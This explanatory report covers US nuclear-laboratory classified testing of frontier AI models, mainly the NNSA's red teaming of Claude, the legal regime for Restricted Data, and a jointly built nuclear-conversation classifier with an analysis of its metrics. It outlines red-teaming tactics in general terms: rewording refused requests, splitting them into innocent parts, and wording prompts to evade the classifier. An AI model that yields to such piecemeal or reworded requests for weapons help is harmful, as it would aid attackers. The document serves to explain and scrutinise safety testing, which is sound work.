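# Classified testing of frontier AI models by US national laboratories

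## Why some tests of AI models are classified, and who may run them

Classified tests of commercial AI models use questions, answers or threat information that the US government keeps secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the main programme. It is a semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Since April 2024 the NNSA has tested private companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, to learn whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon or a radiological one, such as a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material.

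Most AI testing needs no secrecy. Companies and academics write the questions, run them and often publish the scores. Secrecy is needed when running a test requires knowledge that the law bars these testers from having, and nuclear weapons are the clearest case.

### Frontier models, evaluations and uplift

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, called developers, usually test a new one for dangerous abilities before release. Their standard tool is the evaluation, a set of tasks with a way of scoring what the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in February 2025, includes two evaluations on nuclear and radiological weapons. The first has 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering. The second has 87 harder questions that require practical know-how and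 calculation, on subjects ranging from the illicit acquisition of medical isotopes to improvised nuclear devices. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both. The best scores at the time were 77% on the first set and 74% on the second.

Red teaming is less orderly. An expert plays the adversary, rewording refused requests, splitting them into innocent-looking parts and following up on promising partial answers. The results depend heavily on the expert's knowledge, since someone who does not recognise a useful hint will not pursue it.

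Both methods estimate uplift, the extra help a model gives a would-be attacker compared with what they could get without it. A model that recites a textbook gives next to none, because the attacker could have bought the textbook, but a model that can identify which of several conflicting public accounts is true might give a great deal. Estimating uplift therefore takes someone who knows the right answers, including unpublished ones. OpenAI's system card also uses "uplift" for a nine-point gain of GPT-4.5 over an older model, which compares two models rather than attackers with and without help.

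### Restricted Data

Most classified information in the United States is secret because an official, acting under a presidential order, decided that it needed protection. By contrast, the law makes all nuclear weapons information secret from the start, and officials decide which parts to release. This arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to the history *Security Classification of Information*, Congress carried the project's "comprehensive, rigid controls" over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which named the protected information Restricted Data.

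The current law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the DOE's detailed rules under it are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Part 1045). Restricted Data covers all data on how to design, make or use nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to generate energy. Under the Act's text in the U.S. Code, information can leave this category only after the government determines that publishing it would carry no "undue risk to the common defense and security". Restricted Data is never released automatically on a set date.

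Restricted Data has three classification levels, based on the damage a leak could do. Officials mark it Confidential if they expect a leak to pose undue risk to the common defense, Secret if they expect serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

Because the definition begins with "all data", many people describe nuclear information as "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* rightly calls this an interpretation, though Part 1045 supports most of it. The DOE presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until the director of its Office of Classification makes a determination. But if a private person generates the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing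 and with a public notice that may leave out all the details. The two provisions are not easy to reconcile, but on a plain reading, a private inventor's bomb design is presumed to be Restricted Data at once and is formally classified only when the Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs.

The government has used this power, though rarely. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Office of Classification, told the Federation of American Scientists that the DOE had classified a privately developed technology for separating isotopes with lasers. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that in the early 1970s officials had also classified some of the laser fusion work of KMS Fusion, a private company. An AI developer whose model worked out something new about weapons would be in a similar position, though Part 1045 dates from 2018 and was almost certainly not written with chatbots in mind.

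Only some information about nuclear weapons and materials is classified. The DOE presumes that basic physics, generic weapons effects, the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified. It presumes that detailed weapon designs, including those of retired weapons, and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified. Information can remain classified even after someone publishes it without permission.

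Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a combination of unclassified facts can also be classified. In what the rules call association, two unclassified facts may form a classified statement when someone combines them in a specific way. In compilation, a large number of unclassified pieces may merit classification because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. Compilation matters a good deal for AI. A model trained only on public text may still gather scattered public facts, drop the wrong ones and put the rest in order, and the result could be classified even if nothing in the training data was secret.

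These rules may lapse. *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule issued by the Department of Energy (DOE) in May 2026, gave Part 1045 a conditional expiry date five years after July 13, 2026, which the Secretary can extend. The DOE committed to withdrawing the direct final rule if it received significant adverse comments. If Part 1045 expired, its procedures would no longer apply, but the Act would remain in force.

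### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see certain kinds of classified information. The Department of Energy's Q clearance permits access to Top Secret information and Restricted Data. Under the department's *Personnel Security* order, a person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the particular information, and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. An older version of the order (Department of Energy, 2011) ruled out access "solely by virtue of" someone's office, position or clearance. For example, a Q clearance alone does not entitle an engineer who works on reactor safety to read about warheads.

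The same rules apply to companies. Under section 145 of the Atomic Energy Act, a contractor must agree in writing not to let anyone see Restricted Data until the government has vetted them. Anyone who passes on such data intending to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation faces up to life in prison, whether or not they held the data lawfully.

Another rule affects AI testing more than any of these. People with access to Restricted Data must not "confirm or expand upon" the accuracy or classified status of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a comment can do more harm than the publication did, because it shows which claim is true among the false ones.

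### Why a developer cannot test nuclear risk alone

A developer that wants to know whether its new model could help someone design a bomb can test it with questions from textbooks. But its staff cannot write questions whose answers are classified, because they are not allowed to have those answers. If the model then gives a specific, confident detail of weapon design, nobody at the company can tell whether it is correct. A scientist at a weapons laboratory could tell but is not allowed to say, because even a nod would confirm that the model's guess was right.

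The developers describe the problem in similar terms. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 system card that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this limited its assessment of "certain steps in the weapons development process", and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the DOE. From the tests it could run, it still concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the company went to the NNSA because weapons information is sensitive, and calls evaluating these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone".

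It is challenging but possible for a company to hold Restricted Data. It can do so by becoming a contractor, having its people vetted and accepting government security terms. Private parties can also get access permits, but the regulation on FindLaw shows that these concern Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy, which is of little use to someone testing for bomb designs. In either case the government decides who sees what, so the developer is no longer acting alone.

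Much of the risk also lies outside classified weapon design. A dirty bomb needs radioactive material from a hospital or a factory but no weapon physics, and OpenAI's 87 expert questions covered such devices without using classified sources. Other classification rules may still protect particular details, such as the weak points of detectors. OpenAI also argued that fissile material and the plants that make it are costly, tightly controlled and hard to conceal, so a lack of knowledge may not be what stops most attackers. That is a good reason to expect limited uplift from any chatbot. But it doesn't show how much a given model knows, and knowledge matters more for a state or a well-funded group that already has the material.

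### One question from prompt to report

A test question can be public even when its answer is classified. Suppose a retired American warhead called the Alder, invented for this example, had a small latch on its casing. A laboratory scientist writes the question "How wide is the latch on the Alder?" Everyone knows that the Alder had a latch, so the wording is public, but the width, 41 millimetres, is Secret Restricted Data.

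The scientist needs a clearance and a need-to-know to have the answer key. Anyone could put the question to the developer's ordinary commercial service, but it would be a poor idea for the laboratory to do so. If the model correctly replied "41 millimetres", a secret would then be on a company server whose operators have no clearance, and the scientist could not warn them without confirming it. The laboratory therefore wants a copy of the model on a computer that the government has authorized for secrets of this level. Such computers are scarce. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced the first cloud system with enterprise-wide authorization to process Secret Restricted Data only in June 2026, in *NNSA launches Secret/Restricted Data Enterprise Cloud Environment* (2026).

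The model replies "41 millimetres". Under Part 1045, staff must protect the unreviewed reply at the highest classification level it might have, and they date it and mark it as a working paper. A derivative classifier, a specially trained reviewer, then compares it with the DOE's classification guides, which list secret information by topic. The latch is in the guide, so the review is quick. If the model had proposed a new latch that no guide covers, the reviewer would have had no authority to decide. The question would have gone to the director of the Office of Classification, who has up to 90 days to rule on new information. Until the ruling, staff would have had to treat the reply as at least Secret.

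The grade can also give away classified information. "The model got the Alder question right" contains no number, but the developer can ask its own copy of the model the same question and will read "41 millimetres". The reply and the grade together reveal the width, so the association rule applies. Grades of "wrong" also reveal the width, but more slowly. If the question offered four possible widths, three different wrong answers would leave only the correct one. Even a total can be dangerous, since a perfect score on forty questions would confirm every reply the developer had kept.

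The report probably comes in two parts. The rules recommend putting the Restricted Data into a classified addendum when officials want to make as much as possible public, and the DOE must review the rest before release. The developer's uncleared staff might receive a sentence saying that the model gave no significant help, or that it gave some in a broad area. They would have to fix the model without seeing the answers it got right. The laboratory could not give them the answer key for training either. Anything in electronic form that contains or reveals classified information counts as classified matter, so a model that had learned the key would arguably be classified too, and the company could not sell it.

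### The department, the NNSA and the laboratories

In 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act still refers to "the Commission", but the DOE now has its role in controlling Restricted Data. The DOE also oversees 17 national laboratories, which are government-owned research sites run mostly by contractors. Three are weapons laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, while Sandia, with its main site in New Mexico, engineers most of the other parts of the weapon. The NNSA oversees all three, along with the plants that produce the weapons.

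The national laboratories' staff know the correct answers partly because the law lets almost nobody else have that knowledge, and partly because they use it every day. Keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable takes extensive modelling and simulation, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page. People who do that work learn which design choices matter. Other staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) study what a hostile state or a terrorist might attempt. The mission of the NNSA's nonproliferation office is to "deny, detect, and defeat nuclear and radiological threats", according to its *DNN Sentinel* (2026). A test for uplift needs both kinds of expert, one to judge whether an answer is right and one to judge whether it would help an amateur.

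A presidential memorandum of October 2024 made the NNSA the government's lead for testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks. Jill Hruby, then the NNSA's administrator, argued in the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that the department was "unique among federal agencies" in merging science with national security. She had an institutional interest in saying so, but her claim is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons.

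The same concentration makes the results hard to check, because the DOE holds the answers, employs or pays the graders and decides what the public may read. Its rules forbid officials to classify information in order to hide errors, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition, and cleared staff can challenge a decision they think wrong. Outsiders have fewer options. They can ask the DOE to review a document for release, unless it contains only weapon design data. If the DOE withholds Restricted Data, the last appeal inside government goes to another DOE official, not to the interagency panel that hears such appeals for other classified information.

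## The NNSA's tests of Anthropic's Claude

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is the first developer known to have let the NNSA use its models in classified tests. It sells these models under the name Claude. Most public information about the tests comes from Anthropic. The NNSA has confirmed the work and explained why it takes part, but has said little about how it tests the models.

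### The pilot

The NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which gave the first public account that November. Anthropic had released the model in March, on the same day as the larger and more capable Claude 3 Opus, so the first publicly known classified test measured a model somewhat behind the frontier. The testers later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more capable than both, in a pilot programme that ran to February 2025.

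Anthropic has given two starting dates for its partnership with the NNSA. In its August 2025 post on nuclear safeguards, it wrote that it had partnered with the agency the previous April, but in its system cards it dates the formal partnership from February 2024. The two sides may have signed an agreement in February and started testing in April, though neither has said so.

In November 2024, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change from the Biden to the Trump administration. The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic did, at least for the first year. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, described the NNSA as still evaluating Claude in a classified environment. By August, NNSA staff had been red teaming Claude models for more than a year. Anthropic has not publicly named any model after Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one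 that the NNSA tested.

### Moving Claude into a Top Secret cloud

Customers normally use Claude over the internet, and the model runs in commercial data centres. To keep secret answers off a company's server, the NNSA needed its own copy of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) on computers the government had already authorized for secrets.

Amazon made this fairly easy. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, runs data centres that are cut off from the public internet for US government agencies that handle Top Secret information. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic and already offered Claude to its commercial customers. Axios reported that Anthropic had used this partnership to prepare Claude for government use. A developer without such a partner would have had to find an approved host first, or wait for the government to buy and authorize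 the machines.

Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Outsiders have no good way to check this claim, because agencies do not publish lists of the software on their secret networks.

The move also served a commercial purpose. A week before the NNSA work became public, Anthropic had announced a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) later described the NNSA partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. Anthropic's own posts describe it as a safety test of whether Claude could help spread nuclear weapons. The two aims are compatible, but the one Axios describes is closer to preparing a product for a customer.

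It is not public whether testers could enter Restricted Data into the system, which would affect how much the results mean. A Top Secret authorization does not automatically cover Restricted Data. The NNSA's own cloud for Secret Restricted Data, which it also built with Amazon according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, did not come until June 2026. The earlier tests may have run under a narrower permission, or the testers may have kept Restricted Data out of their questions.

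Another question is whether the NNSA's copy of Claude had any tools. A closed network cannot give a model live web search, which an ordinary user may have. When Anthropic tests its models' biological knowledge, it gives them search and research tools to avoid underestimating them. The NNSA could have loaded a library of documents onto its system as a substitute. If it did not, its testers measured only what Claude remembered, and a real attacker would have had more help.

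### How the NNSA tested

Little has been published about the method. Government experts red-teamed Claude themselves, looking for knowledge relevant to nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic says it shared what it had learned from assessing other weapons risks, and that the NNSA adapted this to the nuclear domain.

Anthropic has published a good deal about those other assessments, which gives some idea of what the NNSA had to work from. The fullest account is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic studies whether a model can help someone through long, multi-step tasks, rather than whether it will provide a single fact. It measures success against what a person could have achieved with the tools available in 2023. Where possible, it tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes Claude refuse dangerous requests.

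In one of its biological trials, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25% to the internet-only group, 42% to the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% to the group with Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 group's score was about 2.5 times that of the internet-only group. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of five would create significant additional risk. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

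No public evidence shows that the NNSA ran a trial comparing how amateurs perform with and without Claude's help. Public descriptions mention only red teaming, which cannot measure that difference without a comparison group.

It is also unclear whether the NNSA tested Claude with or without its safeguards. The 2024 report in Axios described an effort to make sure that Claude was not sharing dangerous information, which sounds like a test of the public version. Anthropic's 2025 description of an evaluation for relevant knowledge sounds like a test of the model without safeguards. The two tests can give opposite results, because a model may have a great deal of relevant knowledge but refuse to share it. Its safety then depends on those refusals, which skilled users sometimes get around.

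### The published results

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, citing the sensitivity of the tests. It told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In its August 2025 post, the company mentioned a plan to share with other developers the method behind a classifier, an automated system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic built the classifier from a list of warning signs that the NNSA drew up after its red teaming.

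Anthropic's system cards cover nuclear risk in one paragraph. In the May 2025 card, Anthropic wrote that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on its partnership with the NNSA. It added, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations," and said that the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic" to protect sensitive information. Anthropic repeated the paragraph almost word for word in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6.

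That repetition is a weakness. The paragraph describes an ongoing relationship, so readers cannot tell whether the NNSA tested the model the card covers, before release or at all. The same documents, by contrast, report biological tests for each model, with scores, thresholds and sample sizes.

The missing results matter for Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections when a model passes certain capability thresholds, and it groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A model reaches the lower of the two main thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, for example by providing new weapon designs or greatly reducing the technical obstacles. A nuclear programme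 fits the second description well, but Anthropic's published arguments for placing Opus 4.6 below the higher threshold all concern biology.

Anthropic's overall judgement was slightly less confident in the second card. In May 2025 it believed its models were "significantly far away" from the higher threshold, and in February 2026 it judged them only "short of" that threshold. Its published reasons concerned biology, so the change is not evidence that Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons had increased.

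The NNSA's list of warning signs is weak evidence about what the testers found. The list shows that they considered some kinds of nuclear conversation worth watching for, but they could have written it from their knowledge of how weapons programmes work, even if Claude had never given them a useful answer.

### The delay between release and testing

Outsiders can work out the gap between a model's release and its first known NNSA test only for the two models in the pilot.

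| Model | Public release | First known NNSA testing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | April 2024 | Four to eight weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Around November 2024 | About five months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | No date published | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No date published | Unknown |

The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an estimate, because the November 2024 report shows that the pilot covered the model but not the day testing started. Even so, the delay was long by industry standards. Anthropic had already released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, had examined that version before its release. If the NNSA had the June version, as the Axios report implies,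 it was testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced. By the time the pilot ended in February 2025, Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

During such a delay, anyone can use the model, including the people the NNSA worries about. If the testers had found that Claude gave real help with a weapon, Anthropic could have tightened the safeguards or withdrawn the model, but users would have kept what they had already learned. The delay does less harm when a model gives little help, because the testers still learn how quickly each generation improves on the last.

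FedScoop reported that Brandon Williams, the NNSA's administrator, spoke about the problem at an Amazon event in June 2026. He said his agency had been a leading customer for the world's fastest computers for 30 years, but industry now spends far more on AI than the government does. "The U.S. government can no longer set the pace," he said. He argued that agencies should buy cloud services, which the supplier keeps current, rather than spend five to seven years on a purchase. That would shorten the delay only if new models reached the classified cloud at about the same time as the commercial one.

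### Whether a chatbot adds to nuclear risk

Some doubt that these tests address a real danger. The science needed to build a nuclear bomb has existed since 1945, when the United States exploded the first one, and every country that has nuclear weapons today built its first without a chatbot. The obstacles that slowed them were largely physical, above all the need for fissile material, which OpenAI also cited in its GPT-4.5 system card. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its March 2025 post, it named physical constraints, specialized equipment, human expertise and the difficulty of carrying out a plan as significant barriers, even for someone with a capable model.

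A second objection is that a reassuring result could give the public more confidence than the test justifies. Anthropic trained Claude for the public market, presumably without access to classified documents, so it would be unsurprising if the NNSA found no secrets in its answers. That result would be weak evidence that the testers' questions were good enough to catch a more dangerous model.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to *AI "Born Secret"?*, an essay from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A sceptic can argue that a chatbot changes little, since a determined student could collect the knowledge half a century ago. But the case also shows that the government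 thought a good compilation of public facts dangerous enough to suppress, and a chatbot can compile public facts for far more people than would have the patience to do it themselves. Phillips did not build his bomb, so the case doesn't show how far a paper design takes someone towards a working weapon.

The people who run the tests mostly justify them by citing the government's expertise. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios that companies lead in building models but that the federal government has "unique expertise" for evaluating some of the risks. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, cited a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Neither claimed that Claude had produced any. Both organizations also had something to gain, since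 the agency acquired a role in a fast-growing field and the company a respected reference for its government business.

The disagreement is over how much of the difficulty of building a weapon comes from a lack of knowledge, which depends on who is building it. For a small group without plutonium or enriched uranium, probably little of it does, and the sceptics have the better case. Their case is weaker for a state that already has the material or can make it, because help could save its engineers time on the many practical problems that weapons scientists elsewhere solved long ago and never published. It is also weaker for dirty bombs, which need no fissile material.

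The tests are still useful, because only people who know the correct answers can check a sceptic's prediction that Claude offers no useful help, and the NNSA has now spent more than a year doing so. Its results could narrow the dispute considerably, even as a one-line statement that the models gave no significant help, but neither the agency nor Anthropic has published one.

### The break between Anthropic and the government

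The partnership depended on good relations between Anthropic and the federal government, which collapsed in February 2026 over a military contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to keep its limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that requiring uses to be lawful offered too little protection because congressional oversight had not kept up with the technology.

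The argument involved nuclear weapons but not the NNSA's tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a defence official's account of a meeting that January, at which the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official characterised Amodei's reply as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

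On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. The Pentagon formally notified the company on March 5, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026). Anthropic had already called the step "legally unsound" and promised to sue. A group of former officials, including onetime CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to lawmakers that using this power against an American company set a dangerous precedent.

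The president's order applied directly to the NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy, a federal agency. The Pentagon's label does not govern the DOE, but Hegseth announced that no contractor doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and some of the contractors that run the national laboratories also work for the military. Honeywell, a large military supplier, ran Sandia through a subsidiary at the time. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported on March 2 that defence contractors and federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without endangering their government work. Even after the formal notice, Military Times found it unclear whether the label covered all federal contractors or only those working with the military. Overturning the label in court would not by itself have lifted the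 president's order.

Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, asked the agency what would happen. A spokesperson replied that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the president had directed. The spokesperson did not mention the red teaming. The outcome of the review is not publicly known, nor is it known whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude during the phase-out, which would have ended in late August.

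The order suited these tests poorly. It was evidently meant to stop the government from depending on Claude, but a red teamer does not depend on the model the way an analyst or a programmer does. If officials applied the order to the tests, the government gave up its means of checking for nuclear risk in a product the public could still buy. If they exempted the tests, they would still have needed Anthropic's cooperation to get each new model.

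The government made at least one exception. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House chief of staff had personally approved continued supply to the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence service unrelated to the NNSA. The intelligence agencies lacked enough of the newest chips to run other companies' latest models, but Anthropic's Mythos model also ran on older ones. The contract under negotiation reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording. No exemption for safety tests has been reported, although it would have been easier to justify than one for intelligence work.

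Some government testing of Anthropic's models continued after the February order. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relayed an Axios report that officials had ordered the company on June 12 to withdraw its new Fable and Mythos models, citing an unexplained national security threat. According to an unnamed source, the government had finished its tests before the release and had cleared Fable for deployment. The account does not name the agency that did the testing, and nothing in it points to the NNSA. The tester may have been the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has its own agreement with the company.

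## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that it had developed with the NNSA and the DOE's national laboratories to detect conversations about building nuclear weapons. The classifier came out of the NNSA's red teaming of Claude, and outsiders can partly examine it. Anthropic compared it to a spam filter and was already using it on some of Claude's commercial traffic.

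Anthropic and the NNSA had to build the classifier without showing each other their most useful evidence, because the NNSA had to keep its classified findings secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Instead, they used a list of warning signs and a few hundred invented prompts.

### From classified findings to warning signs

The NNSA chose its warning signs, which Anthropic calls risk indicators, to separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to see it, but did not name the level. The finished classifier is almost certainly unclassified, because Anthropic used the list in a commercial product and promised to share its approach with rival companies. The announcement leaves out the indicators,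 presumably because anyone who read them could word their questions to avoid them.

A warning sign can be useful without containing a secret. In the invented example of the Alder warhead, the width of the latch is secret, but anyone could think of the warning sign "the user wants exact dimensions for parts of a warhead". It would catch the question about the latch without revealing anything about the Alder.

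Listing other signs would reveal secrets. Suppose a certain industrial glue is important in warheads and only weapons scientists know this. If the NNSA put the glue on its list, Anthropic's staff would learn that it matters. The agency would have to leave it out or hide it in a broader category, and the classifier might then let a long series of questions about glue pass. The classifier is therefore probably weakest on questions whose importance is secret, which is where the NNSA's knowledge would have added most.

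Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a working classifier. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers are Claude models. Staff either give a model written instructions on what to look for or train it further on examples, which is called fine-tuning. The nuclear classifier is therefore probably one Claude model reading another's conversations. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier, which suggests that it was fine-tuned.

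### Synthetic prompts

Developers need correctly labelled conversations to test a classifier. Real users' conversations would have been the most realistic, but Anthropic would have had to show them to a national security agency. The NNSA's own red-teaming records, which reflected the most expertise, came from a classified programme.

The partners used synthetic prompts, written for the test, in place of both. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on their comments and repeated the cycle. A spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

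Even this exchange could leak information. If a prompt contained a correct detail of weapon design, an official who labelled it "concerning" might seem to confirm the detail, which the DOE's rules forbid. The risk is much smaller if the label describes what the user is trying to do, whether or not the technical content is right. A question based on a false idea of how bombs work would then also count as concerning. Labels of this kind also suit a classifier, which has to recognise attempts but does not need to judge their technical accuracy. Anthropic has not explained how the NNSA handled the problem.

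People who write synthetic prompts know which label each one should get, so they tend to produce clear cases. Anthropic acknowledged that real traffic turned out "more complex and surprising". Anthropic also improved the classifier over repeated cycles, and it did not say whether its published figures came from new prompts or from prompts it had already used for those improvements. If it reused prompts, the figures overstate the classifier's performance.

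### The August 2025 results

In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabelled benign conversations as harmful, but later corrected its story to say that the classifier had labelled 5.2% of the harmful ones as benign.

Anthropic's text gives percentages rather than counts, but the counts can be estimated. The classifier made no errors on benign prompts, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were concerning. A set of 300 would have had about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 benign ones. A set of about 316, with 12 misses and 85 benign prompts, fits the percentages slightly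 better, but the difference is too small to matter.

The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but with so few prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians often estimate this upper limit for a test with no errors by dividing three by the number of trials. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign conversation in 27 would still make no mistakes on 81 benign prompts about one time in 20.

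The limit is looser for any single subject. If Anthropic divided the 81 prompts evenly between energy, medicine and policy, it had 27 on each. The classifier could wrongly flag up to 11% of conversations about nuclear medicine without the test showing it. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. That may be true, but 81 prompts are too few to establish it.

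The detection rate is more certain because the test had a much larger number of concerning prompts. Allowing for chance, it is roughly 91% to 97% for prompts like those in the test. A bigger concern than chance is that a real attacker would try to write prompts unlike those in the test.

### How many flags would be correct

The 96.2% accuracy comes from a test in which nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. Anthropic says that nuclear conversations with AI systems are rare, and most of those are presumably innocent. Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when concerning conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

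The share of flags that are correct is a more useful figure because it determines how much time reviewers spend on false alarms. That share depends on how common concerning conversations are, which Anthropic has not published. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, used only to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose the classifier screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are concerning. At the published detection rate, it would catch 948 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 3.7% of the other 999,000, that would add about 37,000 false flags, and reviewers would read about 39 benign conversations for each concerning one.

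The test result is consistent with a rate as high as 3.7%, but the true rate may be far lower. The table shows how much this difference matters. Its last column uses the same rule of three to calculate how many benign prompts in a row the classifier would have to label correctly before a tester could be confident that the rate was no higher than the one listed.

| True false-positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are correct | Benign prompts needed, with no errors |
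|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 2.5% | 81 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 49% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 90% | 30,000 |

The result is just as sensitive to the assumed rate of concerning conversations. If only one in 100,000 were concerning, about 1% of flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But most of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with nuclear matters, and a request for a recipe should be much easier to classify correctly than a question about reactor fuel. The false-positive rate over all traffic is therefore probably well below the rate for nuclear conversations alone.

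Anthropic could have narrowed this uncertainty with little effort and without using the NNSA's scarce time. Confirming that a question about how hospitals use isotopes is harmless does not require a weapons scientist, so the company could have generated several thousand plainly benign prompts and checked them itself. These would not have covered the borderline cases that need expert judgement, but they would have shown whether the classifier handled ordinary prompts correctly.

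### The classifier in use

Anthropic introduced the classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards and ran it on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If it screened a tenth of conversations, for example, it would detect only about a tenth of the concerning ones, even if it caught every one it screened.

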